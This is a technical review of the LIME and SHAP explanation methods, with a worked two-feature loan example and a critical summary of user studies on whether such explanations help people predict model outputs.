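# Do fidelity failures in LIME and SHAP explain why they help people so little in predicting models?

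## LIME, SHAP and the task of predicting a model

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Such a model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a film review, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will repay or that the review is favourable. The parts of the input, such as an income, a word or a patch of an image, are called features. Many of the most accurate models combine features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the formula, so LIME and SHAP instead change the input and record how the output changes. From this record they compute an attribution for each feature, which is a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the prediction.

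Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), whose scores are based on game theory, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both methods spread quickly, and in *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

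Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. People who see LIME or SHAP explanations have usually become only slightly better at this, or no better. An obvious possible cause is that the explanations are inaccurate, since both methods only approximate the model and may describe it wrongly. To judge whether this is the cause, readers first need to know what the scores produced by these methods are, how researchers measure their accuracy, and what people in the prediction tests have to do.

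### A model with two features

A model small enough to write out in full will serve throughout. It has two yes/no features. Feature 1 records whether a loan applicant has a steady job, feature 2 whether the applicant owns a home. The output f is an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the whole model is:

f(0,0) = 0.1, f(1,0) = 0.3, f(0,1) = 0.4, f(1,1) = 0.9

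The two features interact. A job adds 0.2 for an applicant without a home and 0.5 for one with a home. A home adds 0.3 without a job and 0.6 with a job. LIME and SHAP give each feature a single number, which cannot express both cases. The prediction to explain is for (1,1), an applicant with a job and a home, who scores 0.9 and gets the loan.

### How LIME works

LIME replaces the complicated model with a simple surrogate model near one input. The surrogate is usually linear, meaning its output is a starting value plus a weight for each feature present. Knab and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps.

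LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, each marked as present or absent. These parts are words in a text, or "superpixels" (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. The model may use a different representation, such as long numerical codes for words, but the explanation does not include it.

LIME then makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off, and runs the model on every copy. Switching off a word means deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. A switched-off image patch becomes a flat colour, and a table column takes a reference value or one drawn at random from some distribution. An April 2016 blog post by one of LIME's developers, *LIME - Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, gives the example of "I hate this movie", whose altered copies include "I hate movie", "I this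 movie" and "I hate". If the model's output changes much only when "hate" is removed, the explanation should give nearly all the weight to "hate".

In the third step LIME fits the surrogate to these results, and copies that resemble the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here x is the input, f the model, g a candidate surrogate from the family G, and Ω(g) a penalty on complicated surrogates. The term L is the misfit between surrogate and model, which they took to be a weighted sum of squared errors:

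$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Each z is an altered copy of the original, and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. D is the distance between a copy and the original. The weight π shrinks as that distance grows, and the width σ sets how fast it shrinks. The width therefore determines what "local" means, and the user or the software has to choose it. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to rule out surrogates with more than K features. Their algorithm picks the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those features by least squares.

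The last step is to display the weights in a short bar chart, with coloured words or highlighted patches. The whole process requires running the model many times. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

The loan model has only four possible copies, so LIME can try them all. If all four count equally, the best linear fit has weights of 0.35 for feature 1 and 0.45 for feature 2, and an intercept (the surrogate's output when both features are absent) of 0.025. The fit looks excellent, since its R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces, is about 0.94.

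A narrower width changes LIME's explanation of the same prediction by the same model. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight in the fit, the two slopes become 0.40 and 0.50. If each one cuts the weight to a quarter, they become 0.44 and 0.54. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 0.5 and 0.6, the amounts by which the output actually falls when one feature is switched off and the other stays on.

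Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some behaviour also cannot be described by the presence or absence of parts of the input, such as patches of an image. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user.

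### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

SHAP starts from a problem of fair division. Several players earn a payoff together, and each must receive a share. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed that the players join one at a time in random order, that each be credited with whatever the payoff rises by on joining, and that the credits be averaged over all possible orders. In SHAP the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and there are M features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

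$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the rise in output when i joins the set S. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i does.

The input is (1,1), and (0,0) is the state in which both features are absent. The features can be added in either order. Adding feature 1 first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, a credit of 0.2. Adding it second raises the output from 0.4 to 0.9, a credit of 0.5. Its average credit is 0.35. Feature 2 gets a credit of 0.3 when added first and 0.6 when added second, for an average of 0.45. The equally weighted linear fit produced the same two numbers, 0.35 and 0.45.

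The agreement has a reason behind it. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all describe a prediction by the same kind of formula, a base value plus one term for each feature present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

They then listed three properties that such a formula should have. Local accuracy requires the terms to add up to the model's actual output for the input being explained. Missingness requires a zero score for any feature absent from that input. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee local accuracy. In the loan example, the equally weighted surrogate returns 0.025 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.825 for (1,1), while the model returns 0.9.

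Defining a feature's absence is harder than the formula suggests, because few models accept an input with a missing value. According to the SHAP documentation, the software simulates a missing feature by filling in values that the feature takes in a background dataset supplied by the user. This dataset can be the whole training set, a summary of it, or a single reference case. The scores then add up to the model's output for the input being explained minus its average output over the background data.

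In the worked example the background is the single case (0,0), so the average is 0.1 and the scores add up to 0.8. With all four possible applicants as the background, the average output is 0.425 and the scores for the same prediction shrink to 0.2125 and 0.2625. The two sets differ because they compare the applicant with different people, and neither is mistaken. Lundberg and Lee define the scores using the expected output given the features that are present, but in practice they had to simplify by drawing the absent features as if they had no statistical connection with the present ones.

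The other obstacle is arithmetic. Two features have four combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version of the method, avoids running through them all by treating the problem as a regression, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's objective yields exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty Ω, fits over every combination, and replaces the closeness weight by

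$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |z′| is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when all features are present or none are, which forces the surrogate to be exact at those two points. The loan model makes this easy to check. The two constraints fix the base value at 0.1 and the sum of the scores at 0.8. Feature 1 alone adds 0.2 and feature 2 alone adds 0.3, which leaves 0.3 unexplained. The remaining two combinations carry equal weight, so least squares splits the 0.3 down the middle, and the scores come out at 0.35 and 0.45.

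Realistic models have too many feature combinations for an exact fit, so Kernel SHAP samples them. For a model with M features, the software runs 2M + 2,048 combinations per prediction by default, or 2,088 when there are twenty. Since version 0.47, it also keeps only ten features unless the user asks for more. People therefore see estimates of the Shapley values, often for only some of the features.

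### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

Ribeiro and colleagues asked of an explanation that it match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input, and they called this local fidelity. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, gave the usual formula:

$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

This fidelity measure is the average squared gap between the surrogate and the model over inputs x′ drawn from a neighbourhood N of x. The name can confuse, because a lower number means better fidelity. A fidelity figure has no clear meaning unless the neighbourhood is specified. Some researchers shrink it to the single point x and check only whether the surrogate matches the model's prediction there. Plumb and colleagues also report this "point fidelity" but warn that it can mislead, because it ignores how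 the explanation performs on any other input.

The loan model confirms them. The table compares the model's outputs with those of the equally weighted linear fit and with the values a reader gets by adding SHAP scores to the base value.

| Input (feature 1, feature 2) | Model | Linear fit | SHAP base value plus scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| (1,0) | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
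| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| (1,1) | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.90 |

At (1,1), the SHAP column has no error and the linear fit is off by 0.075. Over all four inputs, however, the linear fit has the lower mean squared error, about 0.0056 compared with about 0.0113 for the SHAP column. The two columns have identical feature scores and differ only in their starting value.

Faithfulness is a broader idea than local fidelity. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model does, rather than what a person would find plausible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several ways of measuring faithfulness that are not equivalent. One is to delete the highest-scoring features and see how far the output falls. Another is to check whether the scores add up as they should, a test that SHAP passes by construction. A third is to compare the change in output that the scores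 imply with the change that occurs, over many altered inputs, which is the idea behind a measure called infidelity. The original LIME paper used a different test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that relied on at most ten known features for any input, and found that LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features.

On the loan model, these tests give different results for the same explanation. SHAP identifies both of the features that matter, ranks them correctly, and produces scores that sum exactly to 0.8. But it implies a fall of 0.35 when feature 1 is removed, and the real fall is 0.5. Such disagreement isn't limited to toy models. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one metric often came last on another. A claim that an explanation is "faithful" therefore needs to specify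 the metric, as does any claim that more faithful explanations help people more.

Stability concerns the explanations alone. Plumb and colleagues measured it as the average squared distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of its neighbours, where e(x, f) is the list of scores for input x:

$$S(f, e, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[\lVert e(x,f) - e(x',f)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, looked for the worst case instead of the average. Their measure is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a small radius ε:

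$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x,f) - e(x',f)\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}$$

They set no ideal value and used the figure only to compare methods. Their reason for valuing stability bears directly on prediction. A person can use the explanation of one input as a rough substitute for the model on similar inputs only if the explanation stays roughly the same across them. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful, since a program that printed identical scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

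Both formulas measure input instability, meaning large differences between the explanations of two nearly identical inputs. Rerun instability is a separate problem, in which the same input receives different explanations on different runs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design, because each call generates a new set of altered copies, and adds that SHAP's sampling makes it vary as well. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the closeness weights to keep LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Surveys often call both problems "stability", but they have different remedies. Taking more samples reduces rerun instability, but it does not help when the model really does behave differently on two neighbouring inputs.

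### Forward and counterfactual simulation

None of these measures involves people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into those that use a formal proxy and no people, those that give people a simplified task, and those that give real users a real task. Local fidelity and stability are proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim said that performance on a proxy should reflect performance in real settings, but they left open which proxies are good.

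For the simplified tasks, they proposed two tests in which a person simulates the model. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and must say how to change the input to get a different output.

Researchers have since changed both tests. The forward test as first described is too easy for LIME, because a LIME explanation usually displays the predicted probability and a person can pass by reading it off. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore had people study explanations of one set of inputs and then predict the model's outputs on a different set, with no explanations in view. They also made the counterfactual test easier to run at scale by showing participants an edited version of the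 input and having them predict the model's output for it, instead of asking them to invent an edit.

Both versions of the counterfactual test are still in use. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) has users change an attribute until the prediction flips, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal in asking for the output on an altered input. Here "counterfactual simulation" means the second kind, and "forward simulation" means predicting a model's output on a new input. Results from one can't be substituted for results from the other, because forward simulation requires people to apply what they learned from several explained cases to an unfamiliar one. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation is of the same input that was edited, so a local method should perform best there.

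Both tests measure the simulation gain, which is the number of percentage points that explanations add to a person's accuracy. Measuring it requires a baseline, because people learn something about a model just from watching it work. Hase and Bansal had participants study examples with the model's outputs and make a first round of predictions, then return to the same examples with explanations added and predict again. They also balanced the test items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so that participants could not score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.

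Explanations have uses besides prediction, and LIME's developers, Ribeiro and colleagues, tested people on those instead. In one study, they showed 27 graduate students a classifier that they had deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A person can notice a bad cue just by seeing which feature matters, but to predict an output they also need to know how much it matters and how it combines with other features.

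### How the scores can lead to a wrong prediction

The loan model could serve as an item in a counterfactual test. A participant sees the applicant (1,1), the output 0.9, and the scores 0.35 for the job and 0.45 for the home, and must predict the model's decision for an applicant who has the home but no job. The model's output for (0,1) is 0.4, so it rejects this applicant. But the participant would naturally subtract the job's score from the first output, get 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, which is still above the threshold, and predict approval.

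The participant read the explanation correctly. LIME's developer did the same subtraction in the 2016 blog post, on a text classifier that gave one document a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. Two words in the document's header had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and the post reports that removing them brought the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Subtraction works when the model is nearly additive around the input. It fails on the loan model because 0.35 is the average of two effects, 0.2 and 0.5, and the question was only about the second. Occlusion, which means deleting a feature and observing the change in output, would have answered this question exactly. Sarpong and Commey note that it measures one of the many contributions that a Shapley value averages.

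A participant who followed the scores perfectly would therefore have agreed with the explanation and disagreed with the model. *Rules or Weights?* uses separate notation for these two kinds of agreement, which accuracy figures alone do not distinguish. The scoring rule also matters, because an error in the explanation lowers a person's accuracy only when it moves their estimate across the threshold. If the question had been about removing the home, subtraction would have given 0.45 when the true output was 0.3. The error would again have been 0.15, but the participant would have been marked correct because both numbers mean rejection.

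The sum can also start from the equally weighted surrogate's own intercept, which gives 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.475 for the applicant without a job, on the correct side of the decision threshold. Hase and Bansal's participants saw LIME's weights, the intercept, the sum of the weights and the model's predicted output, so in a case like this they would have had the numbers needed to reach either the right answer or the wrong one.

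The same mistake can therefore be diagnosed in three ways. The first is that the explanation misdescribes the model. A straight line cannot represent the interaction between job and home, and in practice poor fit, instability, unrealistic test inputs or deliberate manipulation make the description worse. The second is that the attribution is correct for a different question, since 0.35 is the job's fair share of the credit and does not predict what happens when the job disappears. The third is that the explanation contains the information but people do not extract it. Researchers can check this by giving the same explanations to a trained program and comparing it with human readers, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) did.

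## How much LIME and SHAP have helped people predict models

In three experiments, LIME explanations gave people no measurable help in predicting text classifiers. In two experiments on a table of income records, they seem to have raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, though neither result is firm. Researchers have tested SHAP much less, and its one large success came from a test that people could pass by adding up the scores on the screen.

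### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Most later studies either copy or respond to a 2020 experiment by Hase and Bansal, who tested 32 undergraduates in person. All the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

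The students had to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right on 81% of unseen sentences. The other estimated from a person's record whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right on 83%. In each test a student saw one of five types of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives an if-then rule that makes the prediction very likely; a prototype method, which points to the most similar known case; a decision-boundary method, which shows a short series of edits that flips the prediction; and a composite of the other four. The experiment did not test SHAP.

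Students took both the forward and the counterfactual simulation tests, each once without explanations and once with them. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they predicted its output for up to 32 edited inputs and also saw the true label of each original input. LIME's display listed five features.

Hase and Bansal combined four controls that no earlier study had used together. They kept explained items separate from test items, measured a baseline using examples without explanations, and balanced the items between those the model got right and those it got wrong. They also made people answer every item, because letting people skip items makes a method that explains only a few cases very well look better than it is. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's output.

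No group went through both rounds without explanations, so some of the improvement over the baseline may come from practice, because students read the same examples and answered the same questions twice. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) used the same design in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* and acknowledged that it makes the effect of explanations hard to separate from growing familiarity. Practice probably did not produce the largest gain Hase and Bansal found, because students in every condition had the same practice and most improved much less.

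### The gain on income records and its margin of error

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output on 62.7% of the film-review items and 70.7% of the income items. The table shows the change in their accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. It pools the forward and counterfactual tests.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
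|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME's gain on income records is statistically significant (p = .014). It is tempting to conclude that LIME works on tables and fails on text, but the data do not establish this. The interval for income records runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for film reviews from about −9 to 11, so the two overlap widely. The proper test is of the difference between the two gains, which is 10.3 points. If the two estimates are independent, the half-width of its interval is

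$$\sqrt{8.83^2 + 9.58^2} \approx 13.0$$

The difference could therefore be anywhere from about −3 to 23 points. LIME may help more on tables, or it may help equally on both and the observed difference may be due to chance.

The p-value for the gain on income records overstates how secure that gain is. The table contains ten comparisons, and if none of the explanations had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. The usual strict correction for ten comparisons (Bonferroni's) requires a p-value below .005. Each LIME figure also probably rests on only three or four students, because Hase and Bansal collected at least three complete tests in each condition and then assigned the remaining students to the composite. They rightly computed the intervals by repeatedly resampling both students and items, but with so few students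 this method tends to understate how much people differ.

The composite result is also a reason to doubt LIME's 11-point gain. Students in that condition saw LIME's scores along with other material, but gained only a third of a point on income records. The extra material may have distracted them from the useful part, or LIME's 11 points may have been partly luck.

Splitting the results by type of test does not resolve this. With both datasets pooled, LIME's gain was 5.70 ± 9.05 points in forward simulation and 5.25 ± 10.59 in counterfactual simulation, so LIME did not show the advantage that a local method should have in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal do not report LIME's gain on income records separately for each test. They advise caution about all these results because the intervals are wide, and they report that some students had trouble remembering what they had learned from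 the examples during the forward test.

### Two film reviews

Hase and Bansal describe two counterfactual items in detail. In the first, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model labelled positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which added up to 1.04 with the baseline (the surrogate's intercept). The main negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning, so a student who added up the scores would have expected the label to stay positive, as it did. Students who saw LIME or prototype explanations got five of six answers right, compared with three of six beforehand.

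The second item began as "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", also labelled positive. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the model switched to negative. LIME had listed five words, including the three that changed. Each had a weight smaller than 0.04 in size, against a baseline of 0.91. With those three removed, the baseline and the other two weights give an estimate between 0.83 and 0.99, which is firmly positive. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on the first round.

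A student who read LIME's scores perfectly would have answered this item wrong. Hase and Bansal's explanation is that LIME failed to identify the words the output depended on. But LIME estimates what happens when words are removed, and in this item they were replaced. "Devoid" may have pushed the output down by itself, and LIME could not have scored it because it wasn't in the original sentence. So LIME may have fit the model poorly around that sentence, or it may have correctly estimated the effect of removing words, which is different from the effect of replacing them. The edited sentence is also odd, because a program made it by replacing words with related ones, and Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would read like this.

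### Later experiments on text

The film-review result could have arisen because participants couldn't remember enough or had too little contact with the model. The experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) dealt with both problems. In it, 173 people recruited online, about 25 for each type of explanation, predicted whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. People do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews themselves, so participants had few useful preconceptions. The classifier, a widely used language model called BERT, was right about 90% of the time.

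Participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had little time to forget. After each guess, they could rewrite the review and watch the model's output change as they typed. In training, they also saw the explanation as highlighting on the words, which changed as they typed.

Participants without explanations guessed the model's output correctly 57.1% of the time, and those with LIME 56.4%. After adjusting for which reviews people saw, Arora and colleagues estimated LIME's effect at 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.5 to 5.4. This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's near-zero result, because its interval is narrower and makes a gain of 10 points on this task very unlikely. The analysis may still have hidden a small gain, because the accuracy figure includes guesses on the training reviews, and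 participants made the earliest of these guesses before seeing any explanation.

Participants with LIME paid attention to the highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words 67% of the time.

Another group in the same experiment had to predict a simple linear classifier and saw its actual coefficients, which describe the model exactly. Their gain was 2.3 points (interval −2.1 to 6.7), so even an explanation with no error gave no clear benefit. A third group saw highlighting from a linear model trained to imitate BERT across thousands of reviews, together with a list of the words that counted most for each class. They were no better than the control group at guessing BERT's output, but when they edited test reviews with no explanation in view, they flipped its prediction more often, by 18.7 points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). People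 can evidently learn things about a model that forward simulation does not detect, but LIME did not improve their editing either.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on an equally unfamiliar task. They asked 36 students with a background in computer science to predict the output of programs that detect machine-written text. Each student saw one of nine combinations of three detectors and three explanation methods. The procedure followed Hase and Bansal's forward test, except that the researchers paired each study document with a test document that had a similar explanation, so that students could apply what they learned from the first to the second.

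With SHAP, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.8%, but this 2.3-point gain could easily be chance (p = .551). With LIME, it fell 9.7 points, from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = .006). It fell by between 7 and 11 points for each of the three detectors, although none of these falls was significant alone. The p-value for the overall fall is probably too small, because the test treats every answer as independent, when each student answered for 18 documents and people differ in ability. The comparison between LIME and SHAP is also partly a comparison of displays, since LIME showed the ten most influential words and SHAP gave a score to every word. The software used a version of SHAP that scores words in nested groups, not the sampling-based Kernel SHAP described earlier.

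Useless explanations should leave accuracy about the same. If the drop in students' accuracy is real, they learned something from LIME that was wrong for the next document. To explain why explanations help so little, we also need to consider that some mislead people.

### LIME and SHAP on tables

The largest recent experiment of this kind is by Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*. They recruited 335 people online for forward simulation on three datasets, each cut down to five features. Each dataset had one model and one explanation method. LIME explained predictions about income and wine quality, and SHAP explained predictions about the type of forest on a plot of land. Participants trained on ten cases with feedback, then predicted 18 cases with the explanation in view and 18 without, and did this twice. A control group never saw explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct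 predictions.

| Data and method | Never saw scores | Trained with scores, tested without | Tested with scores in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, LIME | 68.4 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| Wine quality, LIME | 61.3 | 66.7 | 83.8 |
| Forest type, SHAP | 58.0 | 56.6 | 94.7 |

In the last column's condition, the screen explained the test item itself, which helps explain the strong results for both methods, especially SHAP. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so a person who sees that the bars for one class outweigh the bars for the other usually has the answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people did add up the bars. They fitted models of several reasoning strategies to the answers and, after setting aside participants who seemed to be guessing at random, found that everyone who could see the scores matched this strategy. Hase and Bansal had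 designed their test to prevent explanations from giving away the answer in this way. After the SHAP scores were removed, accuracy on forest type was 38 points lower, and no better than that of people who had never seen them.

The fair comparison is between the first two columns, which gives gains of 11.3 points for LIME on income, 5.4 for LIME on wine and −1.4 for SHAP on forest type. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a significant overall benefit from training with explanations, but in their detailed comparisons they found no significant difference between these two columns on any of the three datasets. The control groups were small, with roughly 16 people for each dataset, because the study assigned only about one participant in seven to see no explanations.

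The income experiment and Hase and Bansal's used the same public dataset, with different models and different kinds of participants, and both found a gain of about 11 points. The match to within a tenth of a point is a coincidence, given the margins of error, and Hase and Bansal's figure also includes counterfactual items. Each result is uncertain, but together they make it more likely than not that LIME helps people predict models of this dataset. They don't show that it helps on tabular data in general. The gain on wine was half as large, and income may be a special case because people already have some idea of how age, education and marriage relate to earnings, which could make the explanations easier to remember. In the forest result, SHAP's effect can't be separated from the dataset's, because nobody saw LIME explanations of the same model.

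*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP on a single model, which used five features to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high price. Of the 46 participants, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. They had experience in machine learning or data science, but most had never used an explanation method. In a trial run, people had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

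For the prediction task, participants studied three homes with explanations, one from each price class, and then answered four questions about each of two new homes. Three questions were about the effects of particular features, and the last asked what the model would predict. The model was wrong about both new homes, so knowing the true price class did not help. Participants gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones. The average score was 6.38 with LIME and 5.64 with SHAP, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .582).

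The answers to the last question are more informative than the scores. Participants, who were experienced and had explanations in front of them, named the model's prediction correctly in 20 of 48 cases with LIME (42%) and 15 of 44 with SHAP (34%). Both rates are close to the 33% expected from guessing at random among three classes.

Jalali and colleagues then added explanations of homes the model had misclassified and others near the boundary between classes, and asked the same questions about the same two homes. Correct predictions rose to 31 of 48 with LIME (65%) and 23 of 44 with SHAP (52%). LIME's score was now significantly higher than SHAP's (p = .029), but the two groups still did not differ significantly on the question about the model's prediction (p = .203). The rise suggests that the choice of examples matters a good deal, but it also reflects a second attempt at the same questions,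 and only two homes were tested. More importantly, the experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot measure a simulation gain for either method.

Other recent simulation experiments have tested explanations other than LIME and SHAP. The 340 participants in *Rules or Weights?* saw a single linear model or decision tree meant to describe the whole classifier. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew artificial heatmaps whose accuracy they could set exactly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines explanations that language models write about themselves. The evidence on SHAP therefore remains thin. The only two estimates here of what people retain from SHAP explanations once they can no longer see them, by Schoenegger and colleagues and by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, fall on either side of zero and close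 to it.

### Feeling that an explanation helps

People's ratings of explanations are much easier to collect than their predictions, but they make the explanations look more helpful. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, 4.78 for film reviews and 5.36 for income records, although it had barely improved the students' accuracy in predicting the system on the reviews.

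They then checked whether students did better on the items whose explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to 5.3. Ratings may be weakly linked to accuracy, but they were clearly no substitute for testing students' predictions. In the experiment on text detectors, students rated LIME above SHAP on all three questions about usefulness, including whether the explanation would help them predict the detector, even though LIME was the only one of the two after which their predictions got worse.

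*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people felt they understood a model's forecasts of a company's sales. Participants saw every forecast and didn't have to predict any, so the study isn't evidence that LIME and SHAP help people predict models. Sixty participants looked at ten forecasts each, 20 of them with LIME, 20 with SHAP and 20 without explanations. Those with LIME said the explanation had helped them understand the forecast in 86 of 200 cases, and those with SHAP in 82. Participants without explanations said they understood the forecast in 7 of 200. The paper concluded that LIME and SHAP had greatly helped lay people understand the model.

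## The first view: the explanation is a poor and unstable approximation

If an explanation misdescribes the model, a careful reader will predict the wrong output, as happened with the loan model. The argument that such errors are common in LIME and SHAP rests on three separate faults: a straight line fits poorly when the model curves or its features interact, the explanation can change when the method is rerun on the same input, and it can change substantially when the input changes slightly.

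The three faults have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. *S-LIME* and other attempts to repair LIME mostly address random sampling, which is the easiest of the three to fix and probably matters least for predicting a model.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Take a model with one numerical feature, f(x) = x³, and explain its prediction at x = 0. The curve is flat there, so its true slope is 0. Suppose a surrogate uses samples spread evenly between −h and h. By symmetry, the best-fitting line passes through the origin, and its slope is

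$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x \cdot x^3]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{h^4/5}{h^2/3} = 0.6\,h^2$$

With h = 0.5 the slope is 0.15, and with h = 2 it is 2.4. Each is the correct least-squares slope for its range, and more samples would only estimate it more precisely. The table shows what a reader would predict from each line.

| New input x | Model | Line fitted with h = 0.5 | Line fitted with h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
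| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The narrow line is nearly correct around x = 0 and almost useless at x = 2. Its mean squared error from −2 to 2 is 8.2, compared with 1.5 for the wide line. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the narrow line has the smaller error, 0.0004 compared with 0.42. R-squared does not help to choose between them, because each line scores exactly 0.84 on the range it was fitted on, as would a line fitted with any other h.

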